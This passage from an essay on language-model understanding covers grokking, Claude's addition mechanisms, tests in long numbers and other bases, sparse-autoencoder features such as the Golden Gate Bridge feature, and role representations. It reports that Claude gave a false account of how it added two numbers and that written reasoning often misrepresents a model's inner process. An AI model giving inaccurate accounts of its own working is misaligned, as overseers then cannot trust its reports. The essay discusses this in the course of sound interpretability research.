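The network still has to pick an answer. It can score each hour by the cosine of its angular distance from the result, but this gives 1 for 3 o'clock and 0.87 for 2 and 4 o'clock, which is too close to separate them reliably. A second circle that turns five times as fast helps because it puts neighbouring hours 150 degrees apart. There, 3 o'clock still scores 1, but 2 and 4 o'clock score −0.87. When the two scores are added, 3 o'clock gets 2 and no other hour gets more than 1.

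### From memorised sums to a method

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found this method in a small network that they had trained only to add on a circle of 113 steps. On this circle 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is one full turn and 13 steps. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the network's training. At first the network memorised, so it soon answered all its training sums correctly but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

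Researchers call this sudden change grokking, after a word for deep understanding in a Robert Heinlein novel. In Nanda's experiments, it happened only when training included a penalty for large weights, which favours one compact method over thousands of stored answers.

Nanda and colleagues identified the parts of the network that carried out the rotations. At several points during training, they tested the network with those parts switched off, and then with only those parts left on. The tests showed that the change was less sudden than it looked, because the general method had been forming gradually while the network was still failing on new sums. Its answers to them became reliable only as the memorised sums faded.

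This is a very strong example for the view that understanding is an inner state which behaviour only reveals. Partway through training, the network had much of a general method for adding, but its answers hardly showed it. The researchers could also identify the method without relying on the network's overall score, as Wittgenstein's remark 149 requires. Still, they recognised the rotations as a way of adding because the results were correct sums.

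### Does understanding addition require a single method?

Beckmann and Queloz use the 113-step network as their main example of what they call principled understanding. A model has this when it stops relying on memorised cases and finds a compact mechanism that produces the right answer for a whole class of cases. In their account, the two more basic kinds of understanding are having a feature that unites the many appearances of one thing and connecting such features into facts.

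Beckmann and Queloz also recognise that memorised passages, shortcuts and general mechanisms usually operate in parallel in a large language model. A compact mechanism can therefore exist alongside rules of thumb and be overridden by them. They give an example from logic, in which researchers found a mechanism that correctly tracks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. When the premises are absurd, such as that apples are vegetations and vegetations are institutions, other mechanisms that respond to the content override it, and the model becomes less likely to accept a valid argument.

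Claude's lack of a schoolbook process for addition shouldn't count against its understanding, provided its two routes reliably give the right totals. People also add 36 and 59 in different ways. One person rounds 59 up to 60 and takes 1 off the total, another adds 80 and 15, and a third uses an abacus. We accept that all of these people understand addition. Wittgenstein's B could likewise continue his series by a formula or by the differences. Claude's routes are also fairly efficient. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but only 100 combinations of last digits, and Claude uses what it has learned about these combinations in sums, tables and references.

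A person who adds by rounding can usually switch to another method when the numbers get awkward, and can use one method to check another. Separate rules of thumb may fail where a general method would not. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, mentions a finding of this kind by Andrew Gambardella and colleagues from 2024. The models they tested could often give the first digit of a product but struggled with the last. The last digit of 347 × 286 depends only on 7 × 6, so long multiplication gives it in the first step, while the first digit depends on the whole calculation. A model that gets the first digit right more often than the last is probably estimating.

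Behavioural tests can show whether a model relies on unifying mechanisms or on many shallow ones if researchers design them to tell the two apart, and such tests are easy to find for addition. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad behavioural success can't reveal this difference, but their conclusion holds only for success on whatever questions happen to come up.

### Longer numbers

Random twenty-digit sums can expose a model that relies on a stored table or on a quus-like rule that departs from addition once the numbers are large. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of equal length, from one digit to 100. They set 100 sums for each length and told the models to write only the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most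 models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

Two kinds of error account for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's addition mistakes, 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 63% of GPT-5's. In the first, the model misaligns the numbers, as if one had been shifted a few places to the side. In the second, it gets a borderline carry wrong. For example, in 247 + 351, the middle column adds up to 9, just too little to carry, and a model that carries anyway answers 698 instead of 598. In 246 + 362, the middle column adds up to exactly 10, and a model that fails to carry answers 508 instead of 608.

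These errors fit a system that estimates the leading digits, since an estimate is least reliable when the total is close to a boundary. But children using the schoolbook method make the same mistakes. Bie and colleagues found that the borderline errors often looked like independent slips, which accumulate over a long sum as they did in the grid puzzles. Adding two 75-digit numbers typically involves about 15 borderline carries, so a model that slips on 1% of them would get all 15 right only about 86% of the time. A low score on long sums is therefore compatible with a method that is nearly always right at each step.

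They also found that GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which is harder to explain as carelessness. The model receives digits in groups of three, starting from the left, so a seven-digit number arrives as two groups of three with one digit left over. Someone who adds column by column would find 31 digits hardly more difficult than 30.

Bie and colleagues infer that current language models have not found a reliable way to add. That seems right when a model answers without writing out its working. But a model writes its answer from left to right, and the first digit may depend on the last column, as it does in 4,996 + 5,004. Most people who understand addition would also fail to write the total of two 50-digit numbers from left to right, with no working and no corrections. Bie and colleagues report that several other prompts didn't help much, but they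 don't describe those prompts. They also argue that an intelligent system shouldn't depend on the wording of the request. That may be true, but letting a model write down the carries changes more than the wording.

The version of Gemini that could run code did much better. Its remaining errors came from not using the code or from miscopying the result. This shows that the model can identify when to add and which numbers to add, while the computer does the addition.

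### Another base

In everyday notation, each place is worth ten times the one to its right. In base 9 it is worth nine times as much, and the only digits are 0 to 8. To add 27 and 65 in base 9, we start with 7 + 5, which is twelve, or one nine and 3. We write 3 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 is nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. The answer is 103. Someone who adds in base 10 by mistake will get 92.

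This is a good test because the schoolbook method still works if one carries at nine instead of ten, but the familiar answers become wrong. Knowing that 7 and 5 give a number ending in 2 doesn't help Claude here, and neither does an estimate of about 90.

In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models two-digit sums in several bases. The models did much worse in unfamiliar bases than in base 10. To check that the models could read the notation, the researchers also asked for the number that follows a given one, such as 20 after 18 in base 9. They concluded that the models relied partly on procedures tied to the usual conditions, such as base 10. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses sums in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. Bases 9 and 11 make a stricter test, because programmers often use bases 8 and 16 and models have probably seen many such sums in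 training.

Newer models reason in writing before they answer, which helps. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reproduces several answers to the sum 66 + 50 in base 7. In one, the model converts the numbers to 48 and 35, adds them to get 83, and converts this back to 146, the correct answer. In another, the model works directly in base 7 and also gets 146. In a third, the model identifies the numbers as base 7 but then gives 116, the base-10 answer. Converting to base 10 and back is a good method, but it depends on ordinary addition in the middle. A model that uses it shows that it understands how the notation works, but doesn't show that it has a way of adding that is independent of the base.

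*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight downloadable reasoning models on sums in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of up to ten digits. Each model had 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 sum at least once. The smallest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, got only 8% of the three-digit base-7 sums right on its first attempt, but solved 98% at least once in 32 attempts.

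The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model with an 8% chance of success on every attempt would solve about 93% of the sums at least once in 32 attempts. But 8% is still far above chance, since two three-digit numbers in base 7 can have nearly 600 different totals. The model evidently had some grasp of the method but rarely completed it without a mistake. A person who understood base 7 would also make mistakes, but could say which of their 32 answers to trust.

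Failing at base 9 would be weak evidence that a person doesn't understand addition, since many people who add well have never heard of number bases. Adding times is a fairer test that nearly everyone can pass. If a train leaves at 10.36 and the journey takes 59 minutes, it arrives at 11.35, not 10.95. Minutes carry at sixty, and people who understand addition adjust to this without thinking about notation.

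### Knowing when to add and spotting mistakes

The train question also requires working out that addition is the right operation. Claude's success with the journal volumes is encouraging because nothing in the text told it to add, although Lindsey and colleagues don't know how it recognised that it should. Testing this ability requires problems with the same numbers but a different operation. For example, if a hall has 59 chairs and 36 guests are coming, a system that adds whenever it is given two numbers will report 95 empty seats instead of 23.

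Noticing errors is another sign of understanding, and it comes in degrees. A system with only a last-digit route could reject 36 + 59 = 94 without computing the total, but it would accept 36 + 59 = 85, the result of forgetting to carry the 1. A system that also has a rough estimate could reject 85 too. Saying that someone must have forgotten the 1, however, requires knowledge of how people add. We should therefore ask a model whether a sum is wrong and, if so, what the likely cause is, and include correct sums so that it can't succeed by always objecting.

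### What the false explanation shows

Claude's account of how it had added 36 and 59 was partly right, because its last-digit route does depend on having memorised the sum of 6 and 9. But as far as the researchers could tell, it didn't carry a 1 and then add up the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training shaped its network to predict totals correctly, and it learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, where people describe how people add.

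The explanation is therefore good evidence that Claude knows the schoolbook method, since it describes the steps in the right order and applies them to the right digits. It is not evidence that Claude used the method, and the same caution applies to the rules that models stated for the grid puzzles. An examiner who follows Leyton-Brown and Shoham in counting one good explanation as many correct answers needs to know both whether the model knows the method and whether it used it. If the model added by carrying, we could predict that it would handle longer numbers in much the same way, but if it combined an estimate with a last digit, we should expect errors once the estimate became too rough.

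People also give false accounts of what they have done. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked to explain their choice. One false report about a sum is a reason not to trust a model's account of how it reached an answer. It doesn't show that Claude fails to understand addition, any more than the shoppers' answers show that they understood nothing about stockings.

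If a model writes out its working first, it receives its own written carry as input when it writes the next digit, so the carry can influence the answer. But the model may not use the written steps, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that such reasoning often misrepresents what happens inside the model. An experimenter can check without looking inside, by changing "carry the 1" to "carry the 0" in the model's working and letting it continue. If the model now answers 85, it was using the carry, but if it answers 95 without remarking on the change, it did not get the total from the written carry.

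## The Golden Gate Bridge feature: when an inner activity is taken for the meaning

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model that became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or was shown pictures of it. The feature responded to the bridge's name, to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF" and to text about the bridge in different languages. When the researchers turned the feature up to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model to describe its physical form, it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

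Wittgenstein argued that the formula that comes to mind when someone understands a series isn't their understanding of it. We can likewise ask whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature is the model's concept of the bridge, or what "Golden Gate Bridge" means to it. The feature is a stronger candidate for the meaning than a passing thought, because researchers can measure and change it.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

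At each point in a text, the activations in one layer of a model form a long list of numbers. A single number rarely stands for anything we can describe, because the model represents far more properties than the list has numbers. Each property has its own direction, which is a pattern across the whole list. The directions overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few properties matter at once. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

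A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that tries to undo the overlap. It has a large dictionary of directions and rewrites the activations x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a direction of length 1, each a is zero or more and says how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the following total as small as possible:

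(squared error of the sum) + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first part penalises inaccuracy. The second penalises activity, so most features end up at exactly zero for any given text. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose the activations are two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a total activity of 7. Or it could use 5 of the third direction alone, for a total of 5. Both reproduce the activations exactly, but the second has less activity, so the autoencoder will describe these activations with a single feature.

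Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Claude's activations, without labels for concepts such as bridges. The largest had about 34 million features. They named a feature only after training, by looking at which texts made it active. The sums of features only approximated the activations, accounting for at least 65% of the variation, so the features may have missed a good deal of activity.

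### Three tests of the bridge feature

A feature that is active whenever the bridge comes up might still be a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks. Researchers therefore need to test two different things:

sensitivity = probability that the feature is active, if the text is about the bridge

specificity = probability that the text is about the bridge, if the feature is strongly active

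A feature that responded to landmarks in general would be sensitive to the Golden Gate Bridge but not specific to it. A feature that responded only to the exact words "Golden Gate Bridge" would be specific but not very sensitive, because it would miss "the orange bridge in San Francisco". "Specificity" has a different meaning in medicine, where it is the probability that a test is negative in a healthy person.

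According to Beckmann and Queloz, the feature in Claude did well on both tests. It responded to many different descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge, though it was weakly active for similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. Its response to pictures is particularly good evidence of sensitivity, because Templeton and colleagues had trained the autoencoder only on activations from text.

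The third test is whether the feature makes any difference to what the model does. A thermometer on the wall of a room is sensitive to the temperature, but the heating may take no notice of it. To find out, the researchers steered the model by replacing the feature's current value a with a value c of their choice:

new activations = x + (c − a)d

This changes the activations only along the bridge direction. With c set to ten times the highest value seen in normal use, Claude brought every conversation back to the bridge. Claude said it was an AI without a physical form when it was not steered, but under steering it described its own beautiful orange colour and suspension cables.

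So the feature can influence the output. But its value never gets anywhere near this high in normal use, and a system's behaviour under such conditions may reveal little about how it usually works. Steering this hard also produces the same fixation whatever the question, which makes it an imprecise test. The experiment with the journal *Polymer* was more precise, because swapping one sum's feature for another's changed the year to exactly the one that the new sum would give.

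An equivalent experiment here would replace the Golden Gate feature with one for the Brooklyn Bridge while the model is asked which city the bridge is in. If the answer changed from San Francisco to New York, the feature would be affecting the answer as we would expect a concept to. Researchers could also switch the feature off and test whether the model can still name the orange bridge in San Francisco.

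### The case for calling it a concept

Beckmann and Queloz treat features like this one as the most basic kind of understanding a language model can have, which they call conceptual understanding. They think understanding something means grasping connections. The text a model learns from refers to the bridge by name, as an Art Deco landmark, and as an orange bridge in California, in hundreds of languages. To predict what comes next, the model has to treat them as the same thing. Inside the model, these descriptions share the feature, which develops because it improves the predictions.

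Second, Beckmann and Queloz argue that steering shows that the model uses the feature. They draw on other philosophers who say that an inner state represents the bridge only if it helps cause the system's behaviour towards the bridge, and does so in a way that explains why the behaviour succeeds.

Their third argument is that the feature can go wrong. Many philosophers believe that a concept must have correct and incorrect applications, and that an application isn't correct just because it seems right to the person making it. When the steered model described itself as the bridge, it misapplied the term. On one theory, this is an error because other people can assess and correct the model's output. On another, an inner state is in error when it fails to perform its function. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts were selected for doing so, and some philosophers argue that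 training likewise selects a model's inner states for what they do.

The first of these arguments is the strongest. If the model had stored a separate response to every description, it would be more like LOOK-UP with its table of falls, and the feature is good evidence that it did something better. The second argument needs more evidence than steering, because making a model say false things about a bridge doesn't explain how it says true ones. The third depends on how precisely training determines what a feature is for. A feature for the bridge and a feature for anything that looks exactly like it, such as a perfect replica in another country, would have predicted the training text equally well, so we can't tell from selection alone which of the two the model has.

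Beckmann and Queloz are also careful to call the feature a functional analogue of a human concept. The steering experiment counts against the bolder claim that the feature's activity is the model's understanding of the bridge. During steering, the feature was ten times as active as it had ever been. If that activity were the understanding, the model should have understood the bridge better than ever, but it claimed to be the bridge.

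### What a label rests on

Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that make it most active and looking for what they have in common. If the texts are too similar to one another, the label may be wrong.

Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed this in 2021 with BERT, the model that had seemed to understand arguments by relying on words such as "not". When they found the sentences in one collection that most strongly activated a particular unit, they could often see a simple concept that the sentences shared. In another collection, the same unit seemed to stand for a different concept. They called this an interpretability illusion. It arises partly because any ordinary collection covers only a small part of what people can write in English.

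For example, a feature might respond to anything hanging from cables. A researcher who has only San Francisco guidebooks might find that its top examples are all about the Golden Gate Bridge, while one who has skiing magazines would label it "ski lift". Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same problem with directions that combined many units, so using directions instead of single units doesn't remove it.

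The bridge label is probably good, because it fit across languages and pictures. A further question is how finely a dictionary should divide concepts. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether a network should have one feature for dogs, one for each breed, or both.

In Smith's example, a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, using six directions in all. An autoencoder with room for more features might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle" and "blue square". Each would pass the tests for sensitivity and specificity, although the model has no separate direction for it. A large enough autoencoder could learn a feature for every text it had seen, so finding millions of features doesn't show that the model has millions of concepts.

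The word "feature" adds to the confusion because researchers use it both for something inside the network and for the thing in the world that the network detects. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay that applies philosophy of mind to AI, notes this ambiguity and recommends distinguishing the vehicle of a representation from its content, as philosophers do. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. In Claude, the vehicle is a direction in the activations and the content is the Golden Gate Bridge. An autoencoder can find the vehicle by itself, but researchers have to look at the model's inputs and outputs to learn the content.

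### How does the feature understand the bridge?

Smith also raises an objection that better labelling would not answer. If we say that a model understands the bridge by activating its bridge feature, we can ask how the feature understands the bridge. If we answer that some smaller part of the feature does, the same question applies to that part. We could answer instead that the feature doesn't need to understand anything, but then we still haven't explained what the model's understanding consists in. Philosophers call this kind of explanation the homunculus fallacy, after an imagined little man inside the head who watches what the eyes send in.

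Smith illustrates the problem with chess, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A player choosing a move probably has some mental representation of the board. But choosing a move on this inner board is just as hard as choosing one on the real board, so at some point the explanation has to describe something that simply produces good moves. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. It may choose a move because of how thousands of continuations turned out, even though no part of the program contains the reason.

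The same goes for a feature that is active for Arabic text. We can learn from it that the network recognises Arabic and where the result appears, but not how the network does it. The feature might respond to the letters of the alphabet, or it might depend on grammar. These would be very different abilities, and we could tell them apart by giving the model Persian, which is also written in Arabic script.

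Smith concludes that a representation gets its meaning from what it does, and not the other way round. This seems right. Suppose we copied the numbers that make up the bridge direction into another network with the same number of units but different training. They would no longer have anything to do with the bridge, because nothing in the second network would produce them in response to the bridge or use them to write about it. The numbers don't mean anything on their own, just as the holes in a pianola roll aren't a tune without a pianola that plays them in a certain way.

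This doesn't refute Beckmann and Queloz, who also require the feature to play a causal role. But if the role is what matters, the feature is one part of an arrangement that includes everything that activates it and everything the model does as a result. We would have to describe this arrangement to say what the model understands, and much of the description would cover inputs and outputs.

Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, and he considers autoencoders valuable for exploring a model. He argues against the stronger idea that a complete list of features, each with one clear meaning, would fully account for what a network does. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that he should have rejected this idea more confidently.

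### Baking a cake in a freezer

Inner evidence can also correct a conclusion drawn too quickly from outputs. One way to test whether a model distinguishes possible events from impossible ones is to compare the probabilities it gives to different sentences. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) showed that this method can fail badly. The models tested gave a higher probability to "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to the same sentence with "explorer" in place of "brake". An explorer could write a parking ticket and a brake could not, but brakes have more to do with cars. Under some conditions, all the models did worse than chance at telling impossible events from unlikely ones.

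In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for the distinction inside the models. They used four categories. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable, because "chilling a drink with yesterday" doesn't describe anything that could happen in any world.

Their method is simpler than an autoencoder. They took pairs of sentences that differed in category, recorded the activations at the final full stop, and subtracted one from the other. The average of these differences is a direction that separates the two categories. Suppose that two probable sentences have the activations (3, 1) and (4, 2), and their impossible partners have (1, 2) and (2, 1). The differences are (2, −1) and (2, 1), and their average is (2, 0). To judge a new pair with activations (5, 3) and (3, 4), we multiply each by the average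 direction:

(5 × 2) + (3 × 0) = 10

(3 × 2) + (4 × 0) = 6

The first sentence scores higher, so the method classifies it as the probable one.

Lepori and colleagues guarded against the interpretability illusion by testing their directions on three other collections of sentences. The original impossible sentences described violations of the laws of physics, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, while one of the new collections included biological impossibilities, such as a person about to be born with two wings. In models with at least two billion weights, the directions separated the categories at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. In smaller models, the directions often failed on the new sentences, so a direction that seemed to represent "inconceivable" in the first collection may have represented something narrower.

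We can infer from this result that the larger models have information about what is possible that their sentence probabilities don't reliably show. Relying only on the parking ticket sentences would have underestimated these models. But the result doesn't establish that the models use this information when they answer questions or tell stories. Lepori and colleagues steered some of the models' writing with these directions, but they describe that evidence as preliminary.

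The researchers also needed people to say what the directions were about. Experts had assigned the sentences to categories, and the researchers also compared the models with ordinary people's judgements. Sentences that fell between two categories in a model's activations tended to be the ones on which people disagreed. This match is more interesting than agreement on the clear cases, because a shortcut that only worked for obvious nonsense would probably not match people's judgements on the borderline ones.

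### Words a model is ready to say

A label can also come from what an activity leads the model to say, instead of from the texts that set it off. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, does this with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it calculates

J = average of (change in the final activations ÷ small change in the activations at this layer)

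The final activations determine the model's next word, so J can be used to estimate how much more likely a given inner activity makes each word, now or later in the text. The researchers average over a thousand prompts to learn what the activity generally disposes the model to say, not only what it leads to in one context.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and "introspect deeply". It wrote only the numbers, but as it counted, the lens also showed the words "halfway" and "done", which were not in the prompt. When the model read faulty code, the lens showed that it had registered the bug before writing anything.

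The lens picks out part of the model's activity, which the researchers call the J-space. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences, but it struggled with problems that required several steps of reasoning without writing them out. They compare the J-space to the small part of human mental activity that people can report and reason with, but take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Their results suggest one possible reason why Claude could give a false account of how it added two numbers. The processes it used may have been among the many that it can't report.

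In another experiment, researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "honest" had become active in its J-space, and removing them eliminated most of the improvement. This is better evidence than Golden Gate steering that a model uses an inner activity in its normal work, because removing the activity made the model behave worse.

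This method could help explain failures that behavioural tests have found. Llama answered that Mary didn't know about the mouldy crisps, but often predicted that she would report them. If a word such as "unaware" didn't appear in the lens while the model was making its prediction, the prediction probably didn't take into account what Mary knew. If the word did appear and the prediction was still wrong, the problem would lie in what the model did next. These two failures produce the same behaviour but call for different remedies.

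But the lens identifies an activity by the words it tends to produce, so it can't show by itself that the model understands those words. A model that misused "ironic" in everything it wrote could still have "ironic" active in its J-space. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit into one token, so it has no entry for the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers describe extensions that can handle longer names.

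### Moving an adjective to another noun

Each inner activity discussed so far stands for a single thing, like a bridge or a category. To understand "cats chase dogs", a model must also keep track of who is chasing whom. Adding the directions for the three words loses that information, because the sum is the same for "dogs chase cats".

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models solve this problem by combining each word with its role in the sentence. Paul Smolensky, a co-author, proposed the idea long before modern language models existed. Each word and each role has its own list of numbers. Multiplying every number in a word's list by every number in its role's list gives a table, and adding up these tables gives the table for the whole sentence.

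Suppose that "cats" is (1, 0) and "dogs" is (0, 1), and that the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, we get:

| Sentence | Cats as subject | Cats as object | Dogs as subject | Dogs as object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two sentences now have different representations, although they contain the same words. McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, a downloadable model from OpenAI, while it did tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. When they replaced its activations for the input with the formula's, the model did the tasks almost as well as before.

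They then edited the activations. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the pattern for "polite" describing the object and added the pattern for "polite" describing the subject. The model continued as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the answer that fitted the edited input 90.3% of the time on average. In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked in almost 98% of cases.

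These edits are much more informative than turning up the bridge feature. For each one, we can predict a specific new answer that would be correct for a different input, and the model usually gives it. Moving a whole clause from one noun to the other could even require a verb in the answer to change from singular to plural. Making the word "polite" more likely in general wouldn't produce these changes.

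McCoy and colleagues also asked whether the model combines words with roles or stores "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as two unrelated items. They fitted their formula without using certain combinations, then tested it on sentences that contained them. If the combinations were unrelated items, the formula could place the missing words correctly only by chance. Three such words have six possible arrangements, so it would be right one time in six. It did substantially better than chance on every task except arithmetic.

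They withheld the combinations only from the formula, though, and GPT-OSS may have seen all of them in training. As McCoy and colleagues acknowledge, earlier studies have found that networks are often poor at using a familiar word in a new position. For example, a network that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was the object. A network might therefore have orderly representations of the combinations it has seen without being able to extend them to new ones. To find out whether it can, researchers have to test it on new combinations.

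The study supports the conclusion that GPT-OSS keeps track of who did what to whom in these tasks and uses this to answer. It is much weaker evidence that the model understands "polite", because an edit can move the word from the tourists to the economists regardless of what the word means.

### Do models have to resemble brains?

People who take an inner activity for the meaning might also expect a model that understands a sentence to have inner activity like ours. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) compared the activity of models with that of human brains. (This is James Fodor, not the philosopher Jerry Fodor.) They scanned the brains of 30 people as they read 108 sentences. Many of the sentences used the same words in different roles, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director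 brought the cameraman to the equipment". The journal eLife, which published the study, called its findings valuable and its analysis solid, according to Infobae.

Fodor and colleagues calculated how similar the brain's responses were for each pair of sentences, did the same for each model's activations, and checked whether the two sets of similarities rose and fell together. They compared similarities because a brain scan can't be compared with a model's activations number by number. The table gives the correlations for brain areas that process language, using only pairs of sentences with many words in common. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.

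| Way of representing the sentences | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| Average of the words, ignoring their order | −0.204 |
| Average result for five transformers | −0.045 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.047 |
| Words sorted by their role in the sentence | 0.070 |

The transformers did better than averaging the words, but their representations of sentences with swapped roles were more alike than the brain's. The two methods that explicitly represent roles matched the brain better, although even their correlations were low.

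At first sight, this contradicts the finding that GPT-OSS keeps track of roles. But a model can contain information that barely affects how similar its activations are overall. Suppose that two sentences with swapped roles have the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1). The usual measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, is

(10 × 10 − 1 × 1) / (10² + 1²) = 99 / 101 ≈ 0.98

which is almost the maximum of 1. Yet the sign of the second number tells the two sentences apart every time, and a later part of the network could rely on it completely. Fodor and colleagues themselves stress that transformers do represent roles. Their claim is that transformers don't combine roles with word meanings into a representation like the brain's.

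The models in the study were also fairly old and small. The largest with a stated size was a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. The researchers used GPT-4 differently, to sort the words by role for the method that matched the brain best. That method's success therefore depended partly on a transformer's ability to identify who did what to whom.

Fodor and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning, and compared its ratings with those of about 500 people. For the difficult pairs, the correlation was 0.838, compared with 0.661 for the transformers' activations. They conclude that human-like behaviour doesn't require human-like representations. They had no access to GPT-4's activations, so their evidence combines results from different models. But the conclusion fits what we already accept about people and calculators, which get the same totals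 by different means.

The people's own ratings had almost no correlation with the brain scans for these pairs. Fodor and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that the tasks may have been too different, since the people in the scanner read one sentence at a time, while a separate group rated sentences in pairs. Still, nobody would conclude that the raters had failed to understand the sentences, so a poor match with this brain activity is at most weak evidence that a model doesn't understand them.
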